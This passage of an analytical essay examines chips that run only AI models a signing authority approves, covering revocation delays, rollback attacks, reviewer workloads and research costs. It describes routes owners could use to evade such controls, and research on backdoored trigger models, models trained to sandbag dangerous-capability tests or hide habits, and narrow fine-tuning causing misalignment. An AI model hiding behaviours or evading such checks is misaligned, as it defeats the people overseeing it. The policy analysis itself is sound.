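Public logs make misuse easier to notice. After DigiNotar, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Anyone can add certificates to them, but nobody can delete one without being detected. Since 2018 Chrome has required new certificates to appear in such logs. Chips could similarly accept an allowlist approval only if it came with proof that it was in a public log. If the log were a hash tree with a million entries, the proof would need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the chip could check it without an internet connection.

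Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves that somebody approved an update, but it is hard to prove that nobody secretly approved another one. A log would also help with this, because a secret approval is useless if chips reject everything outside the log. This assumes that the log's operator doesn't show different versions to different people, so independent observers would have to compare copies. A log also can't prevent a bad approval. It only gives people who check it a chance to find one.

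### Appeals

An authority would hear from developers whose models it had refused, users who depended on a model it had revoked, and researchers who believed that an approved model was dangerous. They would all need to know the reasons for its decision. But a full explanation of how Heron helps people cause harm could itself help people do so. The log could contain a short public reason and a hash of the detailed evidence, which a separate panel would examine in private. The hash would show that nobody had changed the evidence after the decision.

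The panel also shouldn't hold any signing keys, or it would be reviewing its own decisions. If it overturned a refusal, the signers would still have to sign, so the rules would need to cover what happens if they don't.

Delaying an appeal against a refusal creates no new danger, although it costs the developer money. Delay over a revocation either leaves a possibly dangerous model in use or keeps a service that may be harmless shut down. One compromise would let three of the seven parties suspend a model for 14 days, after which it would be allowed to run again unless five confirmed the revocation. Three parties can already block a new approval, but suspension is a greater power because it can interrupt a service that people already use. The compromise works only if the suspension reaches the chips quickly.

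### From discovery to refusal

Suppose researchers find that Heron, which the authority has approved, gives reliable help with a serious attack. Each chip has a signed list of revoked models and must renew it every 30 days. Withdrawing the approval would take five steps:

1. The researchers report the problem, and the authority repeats their tests.
2. Enough of the parties agree to revoke Heron. Suppose this takes five days from the report.
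3. The authority signs and publishes list 42, which includes Heron's hash. The previous list was number 41.
4. Each chip receives list 42 when it next renews, and checks the signature, the date and the number.
5. The chip checks the models already in its memory against the new list and stops Heron if it is running.

If chips check models only when loading them, a server that never restarts could keep running Heron for months after its approval is revoked.

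A chip that renewed just before the authority published list 42 could run Heron for another 30 days. If renewals are spread evenly, the average delay is 15 days, and a third of the chips will have stopped after 10. But someone who wants to keep using Heron will wait until the deadline to renew, so the authority should plan for 30 days, or 35 days counting from the original report. A GPU producing 5,000 tokens a second would generate about 13 billion tokens in those 30 days. Because the revocation would be public, everyone would know by then that Heron was dangerous. A 14-day suspension would reach fewer than half the chips before it lapsed.

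Renewing more often shortens the delay but leaves less time to deal with a failed connection. The table assumes that chips start trying to renew halfway through each period.

| Renewal period | Longest use after revocation | Longest outage without interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |

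The period should run from the date the authority signed the list. If it ran from installation, an owner could save list 41 and install it weeks later. The chip therefore needs a clock that its owner can't set back. Petrie instead limits each licence to a number of the chip's clock cycles. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. This is simpler, but an owner could save the allowance by leaving the chip idle, and then use an old approval long after the authority had withdrawn it.

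### When renewal fails

A hospital with an ordinary internet connection should rarely have trouble with a 30-day period. If its chips start trying to get a new list on day 15, the connection or the authority's servers would have to fail for 15 days before Heron stopped. An isolated site, such as a laboratory that keeps its computers off the internet for security, would need someone to bring in a signed file every month. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a one-way connection that would let new lists in without letting secrets out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* adds satellite links and physical delivery as emergency measures.

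It would be worse if three of the authority's seven parties refused to sign any new list, because every chip in the world would then stop within 30 days. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a state which had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign updates and so disable everyone else's. The paper therefore suggests letting fewer parties, perhaps only one, extend the rules already in force.

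But making a list easy to extend would weaken revocation. After all seven parties had agreed to revoke Heron, one of them could secretly extend list 41 and use it in its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that list 42 existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but lets a smaller group block the extension and demand concessions for allowing it. The paper suggests keeping each party's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. It leaves the details to further research.

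Chips could also fall back on a minimum set of permissions when their list expires. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares this to a bill of rights and suggests allowing any computation on a small enough cluster. That might be acceptable for rules about huge training runs, but it would defeat an allowlist, because Heron and its stripped version each fit on one accelerator. The paper also suggests making some approvals permanent, so that no later authority could revoke them. This would protect the hospital from political interference, but those models would stay approved even if they turned out to be dangerous.

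A narrower fallback would let chips continue running only the models they were already using, perhaps for another 30 days. This would give more time both to the hospital and to anyone who deliberately avoided the new list. The authority could not limit the extension to the hospital unless it knew which chips were the hospital's.

### Preventing a return to an old list

An expiry date alone doesn't stop an owner from going back to an older list. If the authority signed list 41 one day before list 42, list 41 remains valid for 29 days after Heron's revocation. An owner could install list 42 to satisfy an inspector and then restore list 41. To prevent this, the chip records the highest list number it has accepted and rejects any list with a lower one. It must store that number in memory the owner can't reset, such as a row of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but not repair.

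Petrie estimates that current chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. If each renewal used one bit, renewing every 30 days would use about 61 bits in five years, and renewing daily would use about 1,800. The chip could save bits by burning a fuse only when the authority revokes something. Alternatively, it could send the authority a fresh random number at each renewal and accept only a reply that included it. That would reduce the secure memory needed but would be awkward for an isolated site, which would have to send a message out as well as bring one in.

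Rollback protection does the same for firmware, using a counter that stops a chip's owner from returning to older versions. According to Nvidia, its GPUs gained the ability to revoke firmware during the Turing and Ampere generations, before the H100. But Petrie points out that a flawed version remains usable on any chip whose counter hasn't moved past it. Only an expiry date can force the owner of such a chip to update.

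### Fourteen years of revoking PC software

Secure Boot uses a list of trusted signing keys and a list of forbidden programs, called the DBX. It therefore faces the same problem as a model authority when software turns out to be dangerous after it has been signed.

In July 2026 Ars Technica's *Microsoft's Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* reported that researchers at the security firm ESET had found 11 defective start-up programs, at least one from 2013, that still had valid Microsoft signatures. People knew about the defects, but nobody had withdrawn the programs, and even a novice could use them to get past Secure Boot. Secure Boot had therefore been easy to bypass for 13 of its 14 years on machines that trusted those signatures. A month earlier, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) had told administrators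 to install DBX updates because of flaws in programs that other companies had signed.

Machines may also be unable to receive a published update. Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (2026) explains that a certificate that authorises changes to the lists was due to expire on 24 June 2026. PCs without the replacement would still start normally but stop receiving new revocations. This keeps the hospital running but leaves software known to be dangerous usable, whereas a chip that stops when its list expires blocks that software but interrupts the hospital's work.

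Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, reports that Microsoft held back the update replacing the certificates on some devices because it failed there, and that some older machines might never be able to install it. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that certificates PCs use to recognise its update servers will also expire, on 17 May and 19 June 2027, and that some versions of Windows will need attention from administrators.

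An AI authority would have fewer machines to look after, and data centres have maintenance staff. But if the chips stopped when their lists expired, a failed update like Microsoft's would shut them down. If the chips kept running, owners who wanted to use a revoked model would avoid updates. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for granting approvals, where several parties can check each other, than for withdrawing them, which requires the authority to reach every chip for as long as the chip works.

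## Approving fine-tuned versions and new training

Premise 5 is that people could keep modifying and studying models at a tolerable cost. Modifying them is the more basic problem, because a chip that accepts only signed weights can't train anything.

Training changes the weights a little at a time. At each step the chip runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error in its answers and adjusts each weight:

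new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Each training step subtracts from every weight its gradient multiplied by the learning rate. The gradient is the rate at which the error grows as the weight rises. If a weight is 0.5, its gradient is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.498. Suppose the law firm fine-tunes the 8-billion-weight Heron on 10,000 Welsh contracts, 16 at a time, which takes 625 steps. After the first step, the weights no longer match Heron's hash, so the chip won't run the second.

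The authority can't fix this by signing all 625 versions in advance. It would have to do the training itself to learn their hashes, and the firm's GPUs might round some numbers differently, which would change the hashes. Training a model from scratch can't even begin, because the initial weights are random numbers that nobody has signed. An allowlist therefore needs a second kind of permission, which covers a training process instead of a finished file.

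### Permission to train

Permission to train is also permission to run unapproved weights, since each training step changes the weights and the next step runs the changed model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes thousands of answers, and whoever runs the job can read them. The permission would at least have to specify the starting weights, limit the amount of training and control what leaves the chip. Encrypting the new weights until the authority signs them would prevent their use on other machines. The chip could also withhold the answers, but developers read them to find out why a run is going wrong.

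Petrie and colleagues describe time-limited licences for large or risky training runs and signatures on individual runs. A developer might get a licence by passing an audit.

They also mention an arrangement that would suit an allowlist well, in which authorities would sign the most popular models and other common jobs, and most chips sold for running models would accept only those. People who wanted to develop models would apply for a licence to do general computing. The law firm could then rent licensed chips for its fine-tuning and run the result on its own unlicensed chips once somebody had signed it. A dishonest licence holder could still train and run the version of Heron without safeguards, but only on licensed chips. The arrangement leaves open who would sign the firm's finished model and how long that would take.

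### How many models reviewers would face

An authority could examine every derivative individually, as it examined Heron. The number of models on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of the work involved. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,500 public models there on 28 February 2026, of which 733,656 had appeared since the start of September, or about 4,050 a day. In late October the counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960, a net increase of about 2,200 a day since February.

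If a full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, then

staff needed = models per day × 365 × hours per review ÷ 1,600.

| Models reviewed | New models per day | Staff at 1 hour each | Staff at 8 hours each | Staff at 40 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, at the rate before March 2026 | 4,050 | 920 | 7,400 | 37,000 |
| All, at the rate since then | 2,200 | 500 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models | 195 | 44 | 360 | 1,800 |
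| The most popular 1.5 per cent | 33 | 8 | 60 | 300 |

Reviewing the models already on the site would take another 16,000 staff-years at eight hours each. An authority with 1,000 reviewers could examine 200,000 models a year, but about 800,000 new ones would arrive each year. After the first year, about 600,000 would be unreviewed, and a newly submitted model would wait three years for review.

The Qwen figure is the middle of a range of 180 to 210 new derivatives a day that Constellation Research quotes from Hugging Face's summer report. Totals vary considerably by source. The summer report gave 151,448 Qwen derivatives, and a Chinese account of the autumn report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), gives more than 170,000. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in August, according to Fortune (2026).

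These estimates could be too high because many of the models are small or have nothing to do with language, some repositories contain no usable weights, and people would upload fewer experiments if nobody could run them without a signature. They could also be too low because they leave out private fine-tunes, such as the law firm's model trained on its clients' contracts, which the firm would never publish.

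The last row of the table is less manageable than it looks. It comes from 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which reports that 1.5 per cent of model repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, while 85.6 per cent have had fewer than 200 downloads each. Under an allowlist, nobody could run a model until an authority had signed it, so the authority couldn't wait to see which models became popular. It would have to guess, or review whatever people asked for most. A model can also do harm with very few users.

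Separating out conversions first would help more. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the family of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, which had 146 derivatives. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and 13 of those were quantized copies, which other people could check by repeating the conversion. If five in 18 new models everywhere were real modifications, reviewers would face about 610 a day, which would require roughly 1,100 staff at eight hours per model. One family is weak evidence for that ratio. The other 128 Granite derivatives were made from other derivatives, so a reviewer would often have to examine a parent before its child.

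Approvers would quickly refuse some fine-tuned models because their names say that someone has removed the original model's restrictions. In late October, four of the 30 models on the first page of Hugging Face's trending list had names like this, and one of the four showed more than 2 million downloads. Many people want such models for harmless reasons, such as writing crime fiction. Publishers would leave the label out of the name if it led to refusal.

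### Small adapters on a signed base

A second route is to sign Heron once and let people add adapters, which leave the original file unchanged. The chip would check Heron's hash and the adapter's size. If the chip allowed changes only to the adapter, people could fine-tune Heron without special permission or delay.

An adapter's size is a poor predictor of its effect. Morris and colleagues improved a model's performance at mathematics by training only 13 numbers, and other researchers produced broad misalignment with the smallest ordinary kind of adapter. A rule that allowed any small adapter would allow both the fine-tuned copy of Heron and the trigger copy.

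The authority could review adapters individually, but testing one takes as much work as testing a whole model, because the reviewer has to test how the adapter and base model behave together. Each signature would have to cover a particular adapter on a particular base model. People also combine adapters. Twenty adapters make 190 possible pairs, and testing each adapter separately would not test any of those pairs.

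People often modify models in ways that don't fit this pattern. A merged model has several parents, so there may be no single base to sign. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded parent-to-child links, an average of 1.6 per model. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 per cent of downloads go to models that people have modified in two or more rounds.

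Adapters do have one practical advantage. An authority that discovered a dangerous adapter could revoke it and leave the hospital's copy of Heron running.

### Approving a recipe

The authority could instead approve the training before it happens. The law firm would submit a recipe, consisting of Heron's hash, the hashes of its 10,000 contracts, the training program and its settings, and a limit on computation. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the contracts average 2,000 tokens, one pass through them takes

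6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁷ = 9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations,

or about 40 minutes on one GPU running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The limit might be 10¹⁸.

Petrie and colleagues explain how hardware could show that the firm had followed the recipe. Each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, recording the amount of computation and the data used to produce it. The next processor would add its own work to the receipt and pass it on. A verifier could follow the receipts back to the starting weights, add up the operations and compare the data's hashes with those in the recipe. If everything matched, the chips would accept the finished weights without another review.

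No such system is in use. IFP observes that developers can't currently make verifiable claims about how they trained a model unless they give someone full access to it. It hopes new hardware could attest that a model has had safety fine-tuning, or was never trained on data relevant to biological weapons, and proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to build a prototype. O'Gara and colleagues say that checking the data in a large training run is an open problem, because the work is spread over many GPUs and only some of them handle the input. A developer might also split a run between several data centres, leaving each verifier with only part of the record. These problems are much smaller for the law firm, whose whole job fits on one accelerator.

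Receipts can also understate the computation behind a model. If the firm trained Heron on answers written by a much larger model, the receipts would show little computation, although the answers contain some of what the larger model learned. Petrie and colleagues recognise that computation could be disguised as training data, but expect the problem to be solvable.

Even a perfect receipt proves only that the firm used the data it declared. The contracts contain about 15 million words, which would take a reviewer 1,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and many are confidential. Petrie and colleagues suggest, as a naive first solution, accepting only data from known, audited datasets, which would rule out the contracts. Reading the data might not be enough. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile by training it on flawed code that most reviewers would have taken for a narrow programming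 exercise.

Approving recipes therefore works best against crude changes. Nobody would approve a dataset of dangerous requests with helpful answers, and the receipts would make it hard to substitute one later. But data with unforeseen effects would pass, and so would a trigger hidden among thousands of ordinary documents. The first approval might take weeks, but the firm could then repeat the approved recipe without waiting. To add new contracts every month, it would need a recipe that allowed the data to vary.

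### Letting licensed organisations sign

The authority could license the law firm to sign its own models, as in Russell's first version of the idea. It would check once how the firm trains and tests models, then give the firm a signing key.

Which models pass then depends on how careful and honest each licensee is. If each of 500 licensed organisations has a 1 per cent chance a year of misusing or losing control of its key, the authority should expect five incidents a year. The chance of a year without any is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent.

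The authority could limit the damage by making each organisation's signature valid only on its own chips. Someone who stole the hospital's key could then run a bad model only on the hospital's chips. This would work for the hospital and the law firm, which modify models for their own use, but not for a publisher whose models other people want to run. A cloud company would also need some way to show whose jobs its chips were running.

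Licensing companies would not do much about the number of published models either. 华尔街见闻 reports that Nvidia and AMD published the most new model repositories of any companies in the first seven months of 2026, with more than 200 each, while the number of public models on Hugging Face grew by about 530,000. Most publishers are evidently individuals, small teams and companies that publish only a few models, and many would not be worth auditing separately. Accounts such as Unsloth, which publishes quantized copies and builds ready for fine-tuning, are exceptions. Hugging Face's summer report ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, so licensing it could cover the starting point of many other people's models.

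### Approval by automatic test

An authority could automate the reviews. Ruling out a behaviour that appears in one answer in a thousand would take about 3,000 prompts. At 500 tokens an answer, that is 1.5 million tokens, which a GPU producing 5,000 tokens a second would generate in five minutes. Testing 2,200 models the size of Heron every day would take only eight GPUs, not counting the computing needed to grade the answers. The authority could afford to run a hundred times as many prompts.

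The test questions would have to stay secret, or publishers could train their models to pass. Petrie and colleagues report that researchers have used existing confidential computing to run tests without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the evaluator. They also suggest testing at intervals during training, with chips that halt the training if a model fails a safety test or becomes too capable.

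Secret questions would not expose the trigger copy. A model can also learn in training to underperform on anything resembling a test of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Repeated submissions also make the tests less reliable. If a harmful model has a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck and its publisher may submit 100 slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. Fees and limits on submissions would reduce this chance, but would also burden hobbyists somewhat.

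### Exempting small or weak models

The simplest way to shorten the queue is to exempt some models, and a limit on file size would be easy to apply. Wu and colleagues found that almost exactly half of the 1.94 million models created before September 2025 took up less than 300 mebibytes, about a fiftieth of the size of Heron. Wallstreetcn reports that, among models of known size, those with under a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date. If these were exempt, most ordinary users would never have to deal with the authority.

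A higher limit would exempt the models that prompted the proposal. If the rule covered only models with more than 100 billion weights, which make up 1 per cent of downloads, every version of Heron could run without approval. Exempting small clusters of chips would also allow this, though Petrie and colleagues defend such an exemption, arguing that a determined person can always find some unrestricted computing.

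*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* would instead exempt models below a capability threshold, such as Anthropic's ASL-3. Anthropic applies ASL-3's stricter safeguards to models that might substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons. Sorting models by capability takes testing, so this exemption would save little work. A derivative may also be more capable than its parent.

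A threshold based on training computation has to specify which computation counts. If it counts only the modification, nearly every fine-tune is exempt, including one that removes safeguards. If it counts everything since the original random weights, every descendant of a large model is covered, including the one for Welsh contracts. Counting everything is safer, but it only identifies which families of models need approval, not which models within a family should get it.

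| Route | What the authority or chip checks | Likely delay | Harmful derivatives that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual review | The finished model | Days, or years if there is a queue | Models with well-hidden triggers |
| Signed base and free adapters | The base's hash and the adapter's size | None | Nearly any harmful fine-tune |
| Attested recipe | Starting weights, data, code and computation | Weeks at first, then none | Models trained on data with unforeseen or hidden effects |
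| Licensed signers | The organisation, with occasional audits | Hours | Whatever a careless or dishonest licensee signs |
| Automatic test | Answers to secret questions | Minutes to hours | Models with triggers or trained to hide abilities |
| Exemption | Size, computation or capability | None, unless capability needs testing | Any harmful model below the threshold |

The delays are rough guesses. A combination of routes would probably work better than any single one. For example, the authority could license organisations to modify models for their own chips, require an automatic test before each signature, and save its human reviewers for models that many people want to run. The law firm would wait an afternoon, but a student who wanted to share a fine-tuned model with strangers might still wait months.

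### How existing rules treat modified systems

Regulators already have to decide when a changed product needs new scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. The Commission set the threshold for the computation used in the modification at one third of that used to train the original. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them under the Act from 2 August 2026.

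Suppose Heron's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. The law firm's fine-tuning used 9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 250,000 times below the threshold. Removing Heron's safeguards might take no more compute than that. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the threshold at first. The threshold is sensible for deciding who must document a model, and a modifier above it generally has to document only the modification. But if it were used to test whether a derivative is safe to run, almost everything an allowlist is meant to stop would pass.

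The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a closer equivalent to an approved recipe. A company that sells medical software can submit a predetermined change control plan with the product. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, explains how the company will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

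The maker of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each update only if it misses no more strokes than the last version on a fixed set of test scans. A change outside the plan, such as looking for tumours as well, would generally need a new application. The law firm could have a similar plan for its monthly contracts, which would use the same program each time, limit computation and require every new version to pass a safety test. Chips could enforce most of this plan automatically.

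The comparison is weaker for a general-purpose model that anyone can use. The stroke program has a stated purpose, and its maker can count the strokes it misses. Heron has no such purpose, and the authority worries about uses that nobody would list in a plan. Preapproved changes therefore suit a known organisation with a narrow task much better than they suit a stranger releasing a general-purpose derivative.

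China regulates the service rather than the model's weights. Interim measures in force since 15 August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. An application that calls a model already on file can use a simpler local registration. By the end of 2024, the national regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year, and local offices had registered another 105 applications. The national regulator has since accepted more.

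Hugging Face gains more models in three hours than China's regulator accepted in all of 2024. The Chinese system is manageable partly because it excludes many models, including those that companies develop or use internally without offering them to the public. It also relies on providers to judge their own updates. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee calls for a provider to repeat its own security assessment after an important update, not after every change to the weights. Regulators can work this way because a public service has an operator they can find and question. A chip receives only the model file and whatever its owner declares, so it can't distinguish an internal experiment from a service with a million users.

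## Costs to interpretability and academic research

The other half of premise 5 is that people could keep studying models at a tolerable cost. Many of them are trying to make models safer, and a signing authority would need their methods to judge the models submitted to it.

Much of this work is interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model between the prompt and the answer. As Heron processes each token, every layer produces a few thousand numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The activations change with each prompt, while the weights stay the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field's methods, which include reading and changing activations, editing weights and following a model through its training.

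### What an allowlist would permit

| Operation | Example | On a chip that runs only signed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Record a layer's output while Heron reads a contract | Allowed |
| Changing activations during a run | Add something to a layer's output and see how the answer changes | Allowed |
| Deleting or editing weights | Set one weight to zero | Blocked until somebody signs the result |
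| Training probes and sparse autoencoders | Train a second, smaller network to find patterns in Heron's activations | Blocked, though a CPU can train a probe |
| Comparing checkpoints | Run copies of Heron saved at different points in its training | Blocked unless each copy has a signature |
| Training small models from scratch | Train a tiny model on arithmetic and study how it learns | Blocked without permission to train |
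| Building deliberately flawed models | Train Heron to hide a bad habit, then see whether auditors find it | Blocked, and a reviewer might well refuse to sign |

Researchers can reproduce the effect of some weight edits without changing the weight file. Suppose a unit outputs 6 and the next layer multiplies that by a weight of 0.5, adding 3 to a sum. Setting the output to 0 during the run removes the 3, just as setting the weight to 0 would. Other people could use the same method to change how Heron behaves. If an authority responded by requiring approval for programs as well as weights, it would stop the researchers too.

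A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from activations, such as whether a sentence is about money. If each of Heron's layers produces 4,096 numbers per token, a probe needs only 4,097 weights. A sparse autoencoder is much bigger. It rewrites the activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one token, in the hope that each feature stands for a single idea. With 65,536 features, it has about

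2 × 4,096 × 65,536 ≈ 537 million weights.

The chip would refuse to run it for lack of a signature, although a sparse autoencoder can't answer a question or write a sentence.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that open weights are enough for many interpretability questions, but that questions about the effect of training data often also require the data, checkpoints or gradients. Under a weight allowlist, a study of 100 checkpoints would need 100 signatures, including 99 for versions the developer never meant anyone to use.

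### Losing the debugger

An allowlist permits researchers to read a model's activations, but confidential computing may prevent it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a trusted execution environment disables breakpoints, which pause a program for inspection, and traces, which record what it does. An accelerator with its own trusted environment also turns off memory dumps and performance counters while it computes. These features are disabled because they could reveal secrets to the machine's operator, but an interpretability researcher is often an operator who wants to see that information. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention interpretability as a possible use of confidential computing but leave it outside the scope of their design.

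The effect on interpretability research depends on who writes the program inside the trusted environment. Researchers usually read activations by adding a few lines to the program that runs the model, which doesn't require a debugger. If they control that program, they can still do this, and the main loss is that faults and slow code become harder to diagnose. If the chip accepts only an approved program that takes in a prompt and returns text, researchers can't read the activations. A secure weight module would also block access to them, because its interface is narrow.

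### A study that used at least 70 sets of weights

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone could tell what a model had learned in fine-tuning without seeing the training data. They ran original models and fine-tuned copies on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and compared middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each sample.

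Suppose the layer produces only two numbers, which average (1, 3) in the original and (3, 3) in the copy. The difference is (2, 0). The researchers added multiples of this difference to the copy's activations as it generated text. They tried this on a model trained to express a love of cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Its reply mentioned a cosy cat coffee.

They also removed the difference to see what it did. For example, if the copy's activations at some token are (5, 4) and the original's are (1, 3), they reset the first number to the original's value, which gives (1, 4). This made the copies worse at predicting their own training text, but two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the fine-tuning had overfitted them.

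An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to identify the subject of each copy's training. With the activation results and five test prompts, it got the general subject right for 91 per cent of the 33 altered models. An agent that could only chat with the models was right for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. An authority reviewing fine-tuned models would want this kind of tool, although the traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data.

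The table shows how many sets of weights the study needed. The last column assumes three mixing ratios, the number given in the paper, for three false facts on each of three models.

| Model | Original releases | Altered models in the main study | Altered models in the mixing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 4 | 0 |
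| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B, used to compare texts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 33 | 27 |

(The paper gives the Llama 3.2 model 1 billion weights in some places and 8 billion in others, but Meta released no 8-billion version.)

An authority would probably have signed the ten original releases. The other 60 sets of weights would each need a signature, and the researchers would also need permission to train the 47 that they didn't borrow from other groups. At eight hours each, the 60 reviews would take one reviewer 480 hours, or 12 weeks. An automatic test could clear most of the models in a day. But six of them had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, as Betley and colleagues' models did. A good safety test should fail those six, but the study needed them because they were misaligned.

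Seventy is a minimum, because the researchers also tried smaller training sets and other variations, and most projects include unpublished experiments. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) compared 140 papers with their first authors' survey responses. In 46 per cent of cases, the author had used more GPUs than the paper listed, and some respondents suggested that the extra GPUs were used for experiments left out of the paper.

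### Models with faults on purpose

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced an even larger collection of flawed models. It includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. There are four versions for each habit, which combine two methods of teaching it with two methods of training the model not to admit to it. The collection also includes models based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B.

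Other researchers now use these models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes screening 13 of them and keeping the seven whose habits were clear enough. Under an allowlist, all 13 would have needed signatures before anyone could test them and find six unsuitable.

AuditBench also offers some support for the view that safety researchers can manage without access to a model's internals. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models found the hidden habit 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations did worse than this one, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' result, perhaps because the AuditBench models had also learned to conceal their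 habits. The researchers could compare the tools only because they were free to build and run 56 faulty models.

### How much research needs the weights

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, found 258 papers that used open models in ways that required the weights. Researchers fine-tuned a model in 67 per cent of these papers, examined its internals in 27 per cent and compressed it in 27 per cent. Nearly 90 per cent of the 258 papers had an author at an academic institution. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing with the models except prompt them. Miller and colleagues selected papers that needed weights, so these percentages don't show how common such work is.

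*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covers 157,446 papers that used language models. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 per cent of papers that used only one model family used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87.2 per cent included at least one open-weight family. Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of the open-weight use in the single-family papers, so an authority that was slow to approve them would disrupt a lot of research.

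Many researchers only prompt their models and could continue to do so with signed weights. Closed models are also common in research. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that 47.8 per cent of the papers it examined from the era of large language models used at least one model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about models, mostly from a 2025 machine-learning conference, and only a minority came from experiments that change a model's internals. However, most of those experiments relied on open models, and they are the ones that can show why a model behaves as it does.

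Most academics do this work on little hardware. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical academic AI researcher in a 2024 survey could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users at Australian institutions, mainly Nvidia A100s with some older V100s. That is enough for most open models in Miller and colleagues' sample, which had 7 to 70 billion weights and could run on one GPU or a small cluster. The A100 and V100 are both older than the H100, so many laboratories might not be affected by an allowlist until they replaced their hardware.

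### Four ways to make room for research

| Remedy | Who gains most | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked research chips | Established laboratories that can satisfy the seller | Independent researchers, and people in countries the seller won't supply |
| Licensed laboratories | Large universities and companies | Students at small institutions, and researchers without one |
| Remote access to a guarded cluster | Researchers who have no GPUs, if the host admits them | People the host excludes, and anyone whose work needs many quick trials |
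| Exemption for small models | Students, independent researchers and poorer countries | People who study larger models |

Unlocked chips would allow every operation in the first table. But a country with 20,000 researchers using four GPUs each would need 80,000 unlocked chips, any of which could run the version of Heron without safeguards. A stolen or resold chip would keep working unless it had to renew a research licence.

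If laboratories were licensed, each institution would be responsible for what its staff ran. Licences would probably go to the institutions that already have the most resources. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the United States, used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on national facilities. Licensing only universities could also exclude a lot of safety research. Minder and colleagues did their study through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and several of the AuditBench researchers were on fellowships.

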